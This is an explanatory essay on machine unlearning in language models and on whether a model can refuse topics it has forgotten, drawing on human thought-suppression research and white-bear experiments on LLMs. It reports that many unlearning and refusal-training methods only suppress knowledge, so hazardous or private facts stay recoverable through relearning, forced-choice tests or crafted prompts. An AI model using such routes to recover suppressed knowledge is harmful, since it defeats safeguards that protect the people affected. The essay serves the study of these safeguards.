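# Can a Language Model Reliably Refuse Topics It Has Forgotten?

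## What it means for a model to forget and to refuse

A large language model learns most of its facts from its training text, some of which turns out to be material the model should not have. *Machine unlearning* is research into removing such material from a trained model without paying to train a new one. Interest in it grew from around 2016, largely because of what became Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Article 17 lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often read it as also covering models trained on that data, but that reading is still disputed.

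Privacy is no longer the only reason to make a model forget. Publishers object to models that reproduce their work, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Some developers also want their models to lack the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

Whatever their reason for making a model forget something, developers often also want it to decline questions about that topic. A fabricated story about a private person is hardly better than a true one, and invented laboratory steps can hurt whoever follows them. *BLADE* (2026), which describes an erasure method, points out more generally that a plausible wrong answer can mislead people, while an obvious non-answer at least shows that the knowledge is missing.

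Forgetting a subject and refusing to discuss it seem hard to combine, because something has to recognise the subject to refuse questions about it, and recognition is a kind of knowledge. Psychologists found a similar difficulty in people, whose attempts to suppress a thought seem to need a mental process that watches for it. How serious the conflict is for language models depends on what "forget" and "refuse" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

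### An invented author

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the model GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned other language models on the profiles, meaning that they trained finished models a little further on this text. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know that a model's knowledge of them came from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the model Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

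Suppose a developer has to make the model forget everything about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the 200 authors. The questions and answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa are then the *forget set*, and those about the remaining authors are the *retain set*. (The benchmark's forget sets are larger, at 2, 10 or 20 authors.) The developer also wants the model to decline questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. If a user asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living, the model must not make up a profession.

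### Removal, suppression and the retrained baseline

The developer could do this in two ways. After *removal*, the father's profession is no longer in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and in which a model stores what it has learned. *Suppression* leaves the profession in the weights but stops the model from expressing it. Cooper and colleagues treat these as fundamentally different goals, with different methods and possibly different legal consequences. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intended, but report growing evidence that many methods intended for removal may only suppress.

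So researchers need a standard for removal that does not depend on how the method works. The usual one is the *retrained baseline*: a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that come close to it. Write Θ′ for the model after unlearning and Θ_R for the retrained model. Their condition is

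Dist( 𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Here 𝓛 stands for a probability distribution over models. Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and a fair comparison uses the two distributions. Dist measures how far apart the distributions are, either in the models' weights or in the models' behaviour, and τ is the largest acceptable distance. If the two distributions are identical, the unlearning is exact.

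Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large model for each deletion request. Part of the appeal of using invented authors is that Maini and colleagues only had to repeat the fine-tuning, without the forget set, to get their reference model.

The baseline is a model trained without certain data, but it may still know facts that the data contained. If the same fact appears in a document that stays in the training data, the retrained model will learn it there. Even for fictitious authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained only on the retained authors frequently gave correct answers about the forgotten ones, perhaps because the profiles resemble each other. A score of zero on the forget set is therefore the wrong target, because it would mean that the model does worse than one that never saw the data.

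### What an ignorant model does

A model that was never trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa shouldn't be especially likely to refuse questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so it is an awkward baseline for anyone who wants refusals.

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a model fine-tuned without the forget set about the father's profession. Its ten most likely answers all named an occupation, including professional videographer, respected dermatologist in Taipei, massage therapist, dietitian and accountant. The researchers scored each answer by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The videographer answer scored 1.2 and the accountant answer 4.1. They also scored a refusal from another model, one trained to refuse. That refusal, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject",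 scored 72 under the first model. Cho and colleagues conclude that a truly ignorant model is unlikely to produce such refusals, and they count them as a sign that unlearning has failed to reproduce ignorance.

The fine-tuning data probably contributed to that result, since it consisted of questions with confident answers and so encouraged guessing. A commercial assistant trained to admit ignorance might well reply that it has no information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but it would do the same for any unfamiliar name. The retrained model has nothing that distinguishes this author from other unfamiliar ones, so a developer who wants a dependable refusal on this author in particular wants something the baseline lacks. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that invented answers are to be expected when evidence is missing, and that a requirement to abstain is a matter of policy, which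 researchers should name and test separately from unlearning.

### Topic information and answer information

A different definition of removal leaves more room for refusals. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and a model had learned that date and then unlearned it, would the final weights be predictably different? If they would, the weights still carry the answer. In symbols, removal is complete when

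I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

where Y is the answer to the question, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and I the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as an exact year.

A model might learn to decline whenever the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa comes up. Its weights then hold some information about the author, since they single out the name, so it differs from the retrained baseline. But the rule would be the same whether the author's father was a dentist or a bus driver. If the rule is all that remains, the weights have zero mutual information with the father's profession, and by Deeb and Roger's standard the fact has been removed.

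Forgetting and refusing involve two kinds of information. *Topic information* is what is needed to tell that a request belongs to the forgotten subject, and *answer information* is what is needed to answer it correctly. A refusal requires topic information somewhere in the system, while removal in Deeb and Roger's sense concerns only answer information. In principle, a model can therefore forget a subject and still refuse requests about it.

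In practice the line can be hard to draw. The question about the father contains the author's name, so searching for that name would catch it. A question that mentions one of the author's books but not the author's name is harder to catch, because the link between book and author is itself one of the facts to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues also distinguish forgetting a whole person from forgetting the answer to a single question about that person. In the narrower case, searching for the name is not enough, since the model should still answer all other questions about the author. Many subjects have no name to search for. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

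### Not allowed, or not able

A model gives a *safety refusal* when it is not allowed to answer, even if it could, and a *knowledge refusal* when it does not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of requests that differ in little except which kind of refusal they call for. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to find, and if the person is real, the request intrudes on their privacy. The replies can look nearly identical, but in the models they studied, the two kinds of refusal were distinguishable internally, though they shared much of the same mechanism. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, also found them distinct but entangled, so that tampering with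 one could weaken the other.

Unlearning research mixes the two freely. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to decline, they used a hundred variations on "I do not know the answer". *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses templates that mostly cite copyright, privacy or the law. The wording affects whether the reply is true. If the father's profession is still in the weights, "I do not know" is false. If the profession is gone, a reply that cites privacy rules wrongly suggests that the model is withholding it.

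### One property without the other

When developers erase an answer without replacing it, the model still has to produce some text, often a *confabulation*, which is a fluent invented answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its cardiovascular risks. One erased model fabricated a description of the drug, which could endanger a patient. Another produced abnormal strings of repeated tokens. The damage can also extend to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In the tests in *REDaCT* (2026), one erasure method made that reasoning incoherent on at least 95% of the prompts about forgotten authors.

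Training a model to refuse, without trying to erase anything, can make its replies look right while leaving the knowledge in the model, where anyone who gets around the refusal can reach it. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology often refused, but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

A user who can check the facts will usually notice confabulation in an ordinary conversation. Hidden knowledge is harder to find, and researchers mostly use three tests for it.

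A *forced-choice test* is a multiple-choice test with no option to decline. With four options, a model that has lost the answers should be right about 25% of the time. A score well above that shows that knowledge survives. So does a score well below it, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answer to reliably rank it last. A score near 25% is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the test covers only one way of asking. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, gave the test to a model that they had made refuse by adjusting its internal activity. The model did well on surface measures of forgetting, but it picked the correct answer 45.83% of the time when it could not refuse. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option does not by itself make the test more informative. When Gu and colleagues replaced that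 option with a remark about the weather in California, some badly damaged models still chose the fifth option.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal activity as it reads questions, then tests on held-out questions. It doesn't rely on the model's replies. If the probe can predict the father's profession, the answer is still in the model, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that the answer is gone. Deeb and Roger note that the simplest probes detect information in a model's activity and can miss information that lies unused in its weights. Probes had poor accuracy on models treated with RMU, a method that scrambles internal activity on dangerous subjects, yet people could still extract the knowledge from those models with cleverly written prompts. What the probe detects also matters, because a probe that detects only that a question concerns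 Hsiao Yun-Hwa has found topic information, which a refusing model may legitimately have.

The *relearning test* is the most demanding of the three. It measures how much of the erased knowledge returns with further training. In its simplest form, the researcher fine-tunes the model on the forget set again and watches how fast the scores recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports rapid recovery on the invented authors for several methods, including training on "I don't know". Because this version of the test teaches the model the answers again, the speed of recovery means little without a retrained model for comparison.

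Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only suppresses them. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, had a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any recovery on that last fifth has to come from what was still in the weights. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, which is strong evidence of suppression. If a model did not recover the facts, that would be better evidence of removal than the other tests can give, though a different attack might still succeed.

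They also warn that facts a model learned through fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from its original training, so tests on fine-tuned facts can make a method look more thorough than it is. This applies to the invented authors, including Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose profile the model learned through fine-tuning. A method that erases the profession of Hsiao's father could still fail on a living person whom the model read about during its original training.

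## Thought suppression in people

To decline questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a model or something attached to it has to tell that author apart from others. Philosophers argued about a similar requirement in the human mind decades before psychologists ran experiments on it.

### Sartre's objection to the censor

Sigmund Freud believed that people repress some of their wishes and memories, keeping them out of consciousness without realising it. He attributed this to a censor, which he compared to a watchman between two rooms. Unconscious impulses crowd the outer room, consciousness is in the inner one, and the watchman turns back any impulse he finds objectionable.

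Jean-Paul Sartre attacked Freud's account of repression in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Psychoanalysts had noticed that patients often become evasive, or break off treatment, just as the analyst gets close to the repressed material. Sartre asked which part of the patient is resisting. He argued that it can't be the conscious self, which doesn't know what the material is and so can't tell that the analyst is close. It can't be the repressed wish either, because the wish is trying to get out. That leaves the censor. The censor lets some impulses through, such as hunger, and holds others back, so it must be able to tell them apart. Sartre thought it could do so only if it was aware of what it was holding back. It would then have to know about the wish in order not to know about it. Sartre concluded that Freud had only moved the puzzle of self-deception from the person to the censor.

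Some of Freud's defenders reply that there is no contradiction if the part that knows and the part that doesn't are separate. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) describe Freud's solution as one in which the unconscious cannot remove a thought from itself but can remove it from consciousness. This would not have persuaded Sartre, who held that there is no knowledge without some awareness of it. Freud denied that claim, so the argument goes no further.

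Other defenders argue that the censor can be less intelligent than Sartre supposed. In *Irrationality and the Philosophy of Psychoanalysis* (1993), the philosopher Sebastian Gardner objected that Sartre treats the censor as a second person inside the first, with its own beliefs and aims, and that psychoanalytic theory doesn't need such a person. A simple mechanism might block any idea that sets off anxiety, much as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke without identifying what is burning. Freud's later theory suggests something similar, since it treats anxiety as a signal that triggers repression.

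The smoke-alarm reply is hard to dismiss, because many machines sort things without understanding them. But anyone who makes it has to accept part of Sartre's point, since even an alarm has to react to something that the forbidden ideas share and other ideas lack. People can also decide to avoid a thought that causes them no anxiety, and then only its content distinguishes it from other thoughts.

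### The white bear experiment

Wegner and colleagues chose a thought of that kind, a white bear. They repeat a story in which the young Dostoevsky challenged his brother not to think of one, leaving his brother perplexed for a long while. They also saw a difficulty much like Sartre's in deliberate suppression. A plan not to think of something is a thought about that thing, so anyone who carried out the plan completely would have to suppress the plan as well.

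In their experiment, 34 students each sat alone and spoke whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice period, the experimenter asked half of them to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes, and to ring a bell each time they said "white bear" or thought of one. The experimenter then asked them to try to think of a white bear for five minutes, ringing the bell in the same way. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

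The students who suppressed first still thought of the bear 6.3 times on average in those five minutes, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. The thought usually came back when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. When they were later free to think about the bear, they did so 22.1 times, compared with 16.4 for the students who had started with that task. Their bell rings also became more frequent during this second period, whereas in every other period they became less frequent. Psychologists call this increase after suppression the *rebound effect*.

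The students thought of the bear about a third as often when they were avoiding it as when they were trying to think of it, so their efforts had some success. The experiment is often retold as proof that trying not to think of something makes people think of it more, but it doesn't show this for the suppression period itself. That would require a comparison with people who heard about the bear and were then free to think about anything, and the experiment had no such group.

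The bell is another complication, because students who have to ring it at every thought of a bear also have to watch for such thoughts. Wegner and colleagues describe a follow-up in which ten students had no bell and another ten had a bell but did not have to speak. In both groups, as in the original experiment, how often a student thought of the bear during suppression did not predict how often they thought of it afterwards. The researchers took this as evidence that the bell had no special part in the rebound. It is weaker evidence about the suppression period, since every group still had to report thoughts of the bear in some way.

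In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues tested a remedy by telling one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind. This did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression, but it removed most of the rebound. Afterwards, these students thought of the bear 21.0 times, compared with 34.1 times for ordinary suppressors and 15.5 times for students who had begun by thinking about it. The researchers suggest that people looking for distractions think about whatever is at hand, such as the light switch or the table, and that each of these things becomes faintly linked to the bear. When suppression ends, they would then have reminders all around them, while someone who always thought of the car would have only one.

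### A search for the forbidden thought

That explanation covers the rebound, but not why people think of the bear while they are still trying to avoid it. Wegner proposed an answer in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) and restated it in the chapter *Why the Mind Wanders*. He argues that controlling anything requires one part to make a change and another to check whether the change has happened. A thermostat has both parts, and so does an attempt to control one's own mind.

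Suppose somebody decides not to think of a white bear. An *operating process* starts looking for other things to think about, such as the weather or lunch. It is conscious and takes effort, so other demands on the mind easily interrupt it. Meanwhile a *monitor* searches ideas and sensations that have not yet reached consciousness for signs that control has failed, in this case the white bear. The monitor is unconscious, needs little effort and keeps running as long as the person intends to suppress the thought. If it finds the bear, it restarts the operating process, which brings in another distraction.

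Looking for an idea makes it more *accessible*, meaning readier to come to mind, much as having just heard a word makes it easier to recognise. This does little harm as long as the operating process keeps consciousness full of other things. But the operating process needs mental capacity, and anything else that uses this capacity weakens the process. Psychologists call such demands *cognitive load*, and examples include a deadline, a number to memorise or ordinary stress. The monitor needs so little capacity that load hardly affects it, so it keeps making the bear more accessible even when the operating process is too weak to do much to keep the bear out.

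Wegner therefore predicts that people under load who try not to think of the bear will think of it more often than people who never tried to avoid it. If load only stopped them from suppressing, the two groups would think of it about equally often, but a monitor that is also at work should make the thought more frequent. Researchers call this increase the *immediate enhancement effect*, to distinguish it from the rebound that comes after suppression has ended.

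Wegner in effect accepts Sartre's premise that the mind has to hold a thought in order to keep it out. He sees no contradiction, since the monitor can hold the thought unconsciously, but he thinks that having to hold it makes suppression fragile. Wegner and Smart later introduced the term *deep activation* for a thought that is highly accessible but not conscious.

### Suppression under load

Wegner and Ralph Erber tested the prediction in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992). They asked some people to avoid thinking of a word such as "house" and others to concentrate on it. Both groups then heard prompts and answered each with an associated word. When they had to answer quickly, people suppressing "house" gave it in reply to related prompts such as "home" more often than people concentrating on it.

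In a second experiment, people named the colours of words on a screen. People tend to do this more slowly when a word's meaning draws their attention. Those who were trying not to think of a word while remembering a long number were slower to name the colour of that word than of other words. Suppression had no such effect when the number was easier to remember.

The word-association result doesn't fit the idea that load merely makes people forget their instructions. Forgetting would explain why suppression breaks down, but not why the suppressors said "house" more often than the other group. If hurry had made both groups forget, they should have said it about equally often.

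A harder problem is that the comparison group is told to concentrate on the thought. Under Wegner's theory, load also disrupts concentration, because a person trying to think of a house has a mental monitor that searches for everything else. If the gap between the groups widens under load, the cause could be that suppressors think of the word more or that concentrators think of it less. An experiment needs a group with no instruction about the thought to distinguish these explanations.

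Wegner describes an experiment he ran with Erber and Bowman in which people completed sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are...". "Popular" counted as an egalitarian ending and "cheap" as a sexist one. Some participants were told to try not to be sexist, and the others got no special instructions. Those trying not to be sexist gave fewer sexist endings than the others when they had up to ten seconds to answer, but more when they had to answer at once. This was true of men and women, and of people with more and less sexist attitudes.

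*How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes a similar result from a study of secrets by Lane, Groisman and Ferreira. A speaker had to describe a triangle to a listener who could see it. The speaker could also see a larger triangle, hidden from the listener. Calling the visible shape "the triangle" would have been enough to identify it. Speakers told to conceal the hidden triangle were more likely to say "the small triangle", which revealed that there was another one. These two studies are better evidence than most that trying to hold something back can make people more likely to reveal it, though both concern what people say, and neither measured a monitor directly.

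The evidence for the monitor itself is less direct. *Why the Mind Wanders* cites a burst of electrical activity in the brain that peaks about a tenth of a second after a person's muscles begin to make a mistake. It also describes patients with massive frontal lobe damage who, when asked to squeeze a bulb three times, might squeeze it six times or not at all and then report having squeezed it three times. Both findings suggest that the brain has some means of detecting errors, but they don't show that it searches unconsciously for one particular thought.

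Some evidence also counts against the idea that the monitor takes little mental effort. In word-recognition experiments, watching for a word made it easier to recognise, as Wegner would expect. But people could strengthen the effect at will, and mental load weakened it, even though load isn't supposed to affect the monitor. If load slows the monitor as well as the distraction, the theory no longer clearly predicts that a busy person trying to suppress a thought will do worse than someone who isn't trying.

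### How large the effects are

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) pooled the controlled experiments in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* and found a rebound but no immediate enhancement. People had the thought less often than the comparison groups while suppressing it, and more often only afterwards. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* also notes that the excess in the original white bear data appears only after suppression. A later meta-analysis by Magee and colleagues also found that people had the target thought less often while suppressing it.

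Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, objected that these analyses had not tested the theory fairly, because they did not separate experiments with cognitive load from those without it. They collected 31 studies and expressed each result as

d = (M_suppress − M_concentrate) / SD

Here M_suppress is the average score for the target thought among people suppressing it, M_concentrate is the average among people concentrating on it, and SD is the standard deviation within the groups. A positive d means suppressors had the thought more often, or that it was more accessible to them. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

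| When the researchers measured the thought | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression, all studies | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

People who have nothing else to do are good at suppressing a thought, at least compared with people who are trying to have it. When they also have another mental task, the difference between the two groups reverses, as Wegner predicted. The difference changes by 1.73 between the two conditions, which is a large change and the best support for his theory.

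The figure of 0.34 has the weakness described above, because Wang and colleagues left out studies whose comparison group could think about anything. They did this to test Wegner's claim in its original form, and they note that some of the contrast comes from participants who were told to concentrate but failed to. They also point out that the studies that found the effect under load relied on measures such as reaction times instead of people's own reports. Load may therefore make a suppressed thought more accessible without often making people notice it.

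The evidence for the rebound is weaker than its fame suggests. Small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero, although they caution that the correction is imprecise when results vary as much as these do. Only three of the rebound results came from studies with load, too few to tell whether load affects the rebound. Wegner had conceded in 2009 that ironic effects are often small, and that experimenters often need artificial loads or time pressure to produce them.

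### Blocking a memory until it fades

Michael Anderson and Collin Green, in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories by Executive Control* (2001), report a result that seems to contradict Wegner. Their participants learned pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until they could reliably recall the second word when shown the first. In the next phase, they saw only the first word. For some pairs, they had to recall the second word. For others, they had to keep looking at the first word while keeping the second out of mind, up to 16 times per pair. The remaining pairs did not appear in this phase and served as a baseline. Psychologists call this procedure *think/no-think*.

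At the end, participants had to supply every missing partner, including the ones they had been blocking. They remembered fewer of the blocked words than of the baseline words. To check whether participants had only learned to associate "ordeal" with something else, Anderson and Green also tested them with a new cue, the category "insect" and the first letter of the word. Recall of "roach" was still worse than the baseline, which suggests that the memory had become harder to retrieve whatever the cue.

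Other laboratories have not always found the effect. *Failures to Find Suppression of Episodic Memories in the Think/No-Think Paradigm* (Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, 2006) describes unsuccessful attempts to replicate it. A later meta-analysis of 25 studies estimated an effect size of 0.28 in healthy people (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), larger than in people prone to intrusive thoughts. An effect of that size is easy to miss with a few dozen participants, so some experiments would probably fail to find it even if it is real. People still remember most of the words they have blocked, and forget only a few more than they otherwise would.

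Psychologists at Trinity University later had students practise suppressing words, then showed them the cues again and asked them to say whatever came to mind. The students produced the suppressed words less often than the baseline words. Wegner and Erber had found the reverse with a similar test, but their participants were in a hurry and were still trying to suppress the word as they answered. The two results are compatible if a thought comes to mind more easily while a hurried person is trying to suppress it, and less easily after many successful attempts to block it.

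Wegner's explanation is that think/no-think involves many forbidden words at once, which may spread the monitor too thinly to interfere much. That could be right, but the presence of a cue may matter more. People avoiding the white bear have to do so continuously, with no outside signal that it is about to appear. In think/no-think, the experimenter shows a word that marks the moment to block, so participants can act on "ordeal" without first searching their minds for "roach". They still need to recognise the cue, but that isn't the same as keeping the answer ready.

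Both lines of research show that suppression takes effort and that some of the memory survives it. Difficult counting tasks reduce the forgetting in think/no-think experiments, just as mental load weakens the suppression of a single thought. A person who fails to recall "roach" when given a cue may still recognise it, or relearn the pair faster than a new one, so poor recall doesn't show that the memory has gone.

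### What a monitor is for

Everyone in these experiments still had the thought or memory they were trying to suppress. Wegner writes that the operating process and the monitor exist only while someone is trying to control their thoughts. People who have forgotten a neighbour's phone number don't have to guard against blurting it out. If asked for it, they say they don't know. How they can tell that they don't know is a separate question from how they would keep a secret.

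Wegner's theory is about hiding knowledge that one still has, so it doesn't support the general claim that refusing to discuss a subject requires knowing it. The theory also describes how human minds happen to work, with limited capacity and a search that makes its own target more accessible. A different system might detect a forbidden subject without making it any more likely to come up.

Whether another system behaves like a person in this respect is something researchers can test, and some have given white bear instructions to language models. The psychology suggests what to look for:

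1. While the system is avoiding a topic, the topic should be more accessible than it would be without the ban. The comparison has to mention the topic too, since merely naming a white bear brings it to mind. A system with instructions to discuss the topic is the wrong comparison.

2. A demanding second task should make the forbidden topic come up more often than it would if there had been no ban. If the second task merely makes the system worse at following all its instructions, that shows limited capacity, and gives no reason to suppose that a monitor is working against the ban.

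3. There should be two separable processes. Disabling the one that supplies other material should let the topic through. Disabling the one that searches for the topic should lower the topic's accessibility, but should also leave the system worse at catching its own slips. Psychologists can't do this cleanly in people.

4. If the system carries anything over from the period of suppression, the topic should rebound when the ban ends, and a single fixed replacement should reduce the rebound, as the red Volkswagen did. Given how uncertain the rebound is in people, its absence would be weak evidence against the theory.

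5. A ban on one item should backfire more than a ban on many, if Wegner is right about why think/no-think turns out differently.

6. A system that has lost the information, and is not trying to hide anything, should show none of these effects. If questions about the topic still make the missing answer more accessible, then the answer was never fully lost.

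## Keeping silent about knowledge that is still there

A developer can stop a model from discussing a subject without removing anything it knows. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not mention Hsiao Yun-Hwa". This changes no weights, so the knowledge is available again as soon as the instruction is gone. The other way is to train the model to reply "I don't know", which changes the weights but may leave the stored facts intact. An instruction is closer to what Wegner asked of his students, and several groups have now tried white bear experiments on language models.

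### Telling a model not to mention a white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a banned concept can still be read from a model's internal activity while the model obeys the ban. They chose 17 kinds of concept, including white bears, weapons, self-harm, religion and fraud. For each, they collected alternative names, descriptions that avoid the name, sentences that contain the concept and similar sentences that don't. They trained probes on the sentences. Some of the sentences without the concept were deliberately close to it, such as "A large animal moved through the snow", so that a probe for white bears could not succeed just by detecting snow.

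They then wrote 136 short tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave the model each task in five versions:

- the task alone
- the task with a request to include a white bear
- the task with the instruction "Do not mention white bear"
- the task with a ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", which describes the bear without naming it
- the task with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers

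Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Models of this kind process text in a series of layers, and the researchers trained separate probes for each layer. A probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the activity indicates the concept. When the probes read the activity at the words for the concept, the average score at layer 12 was 0.14 for the task alone, 0.83 with the ban and 0.90 with the request. From layer 8 to the end of the model, the ban always scored slightly below the request, by 0.02 to 0.07, and far above the task alone. Ramnauth and Scassellati summarise the pattern as

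f(h_mentioned) > f(h_suppressed) ≫ f(h_absent)

where h is the model's internal activity in each condition and f is the probe's score. A full white bear effect would put the suppressed concept first.

The same order appeared in two other models when the ban used only a description. These scores are averages over all layers:

| Model | Task alone | Ban on a description of the concept | Request to include the concept |
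|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

In one measurement, the ban did score well above the request. When the probes read only the last word or word fragment, the score at layer 3 was 0.67 with the ban, 0.37 with the request and 0.39 for the task alone. Word order is a likelier explanation for this gap than the effect Wegner predicted. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with a different word, and a model's early layers mostly represent the current word and its close neighbours. The peak faded in deeper layers.

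The researchers also looked at *attention heads*, components that each draw information from particular earlier words. On average, the heads attended to the concept slightly less under the ban than under the request, although a model monitoring for a banned concept might be expected to attend to it more. A few heads did attend to it more under the ban, most of all one in layer 14, which gave the concept an extra 7% of its attention. That head also attended more to the concept when that concept was banned than when something unrelated was banned, but the average over all heads was indistinguishable between the two bans. This comparison used seven pairs of prompts, and Llama has about a thousand heads, so a few would probably show a difference as large as that head's by chance.

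The last test was whether the banned concept influenced what the model wrote. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the model named the concept in 48% of its texts when asked to include it, in 10% when given the task alone, and never under the ban. The zero is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because they excluded texts that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression. They count 375 texts for the ban and 408 for the task alone. If the 33 missing texts were all violations, the model broke the ban about 8% of the time, close to the 10% rate for the task alone.

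Ramnauth and Scassellati also scored how close each text was in meaning to the banned concept. Texts written under the ban scored 0.284, against 0.275 for the task alone, a small but statistically reliable difference. When self-harm was banned, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. They take this as a sign that the suppressed concept still influences the writing. Their control weakens that interpretation, because texts written under an unrelated ban, such as a ban on flowers when the concept was white bears, scored higher still, at 0.299. The small increase therefore seems to come from adding any prohibition, and banning the concept itself, if anything, reduces it.

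### What the prompt itself contributes

All these comparisons have a problem that the psychologists also faced. An instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear", and a probe for white bears will respond to them regardless of the rest of the sentence. Banning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" avoids the name, but the description fits almost nothing else. The large gap between prompts with the ban and prompts with the task alone may therefore show only that the model has processed its instructions. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not include a prompt that mentioned a white bear in passing, which would have been a fairer comparison.

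Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reduced the problem by measuring activity while the model wrote its reply, instead of while it read the prompt. Lindsey asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence. The prompt also told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey had already found a pattern of activity associated with each word, and then measured how closely the model's activity matched it as the model wrote the sentence.

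In every model the match was stronger with "think about" than with "don't think about". Most models still showed more trace of the word under "don't think about" than of baseline words. Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instructions. But "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so the models were not merely reacting to a negative near the word.

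Other researchers have also found this difference. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports it in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights, with no clear trend by size, and *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker version in one more model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports it in a model that processes images. While the model wrote "This is a photo of a..." and the name of the pictured object, it was under an instruction either to imagine something else or not to think about it. In the later layers, the instruction to imagine the concept left a stronger trace for at least 95% of the concepts tested. Both instructions name the concept, so the name alone can't explain the difference.

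The trace that remains under "don't think about" is harder to interpret, since Lindsey's baseline words did not appear in the prompt. It could come entirely from reading the word "aquariums" and not from the attempt to suppress it. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, in which Kowalski and colleagues tested 25 open models. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: an instruction not to think about a concept made the concept only as detectable as if nobody had mentioned it. A rebound would have made it more detectable. Lindsey's models did not suppress the word quite so completely, perhaps because the models and the measurements differ, but neither result resembles a person's inability to stop thinking about the bear.

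Very small models also show the difference, which makes an elaborate explanation less likely. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* suggests that attention simply tags the word as something to use or ignore. An instruction could then raise or lower a concept's influence without any process that searches for lapses.

### Putting text between the ban and the test

Wegner expected suppression to backfire when people have something else to do. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tried to create a similar burden for language models. A typical prompt asks for some writing about farm animals, says "Do not mention sheep", and continues with filler, which ranges from nothing to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). The filler is either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive. The researchers then measured how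 likely the model was to produce "sheep" as its next word. They used about 5,000 such prompts and nine open models, from the small GPT-2 of 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their measure of rebound is

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − μ_base

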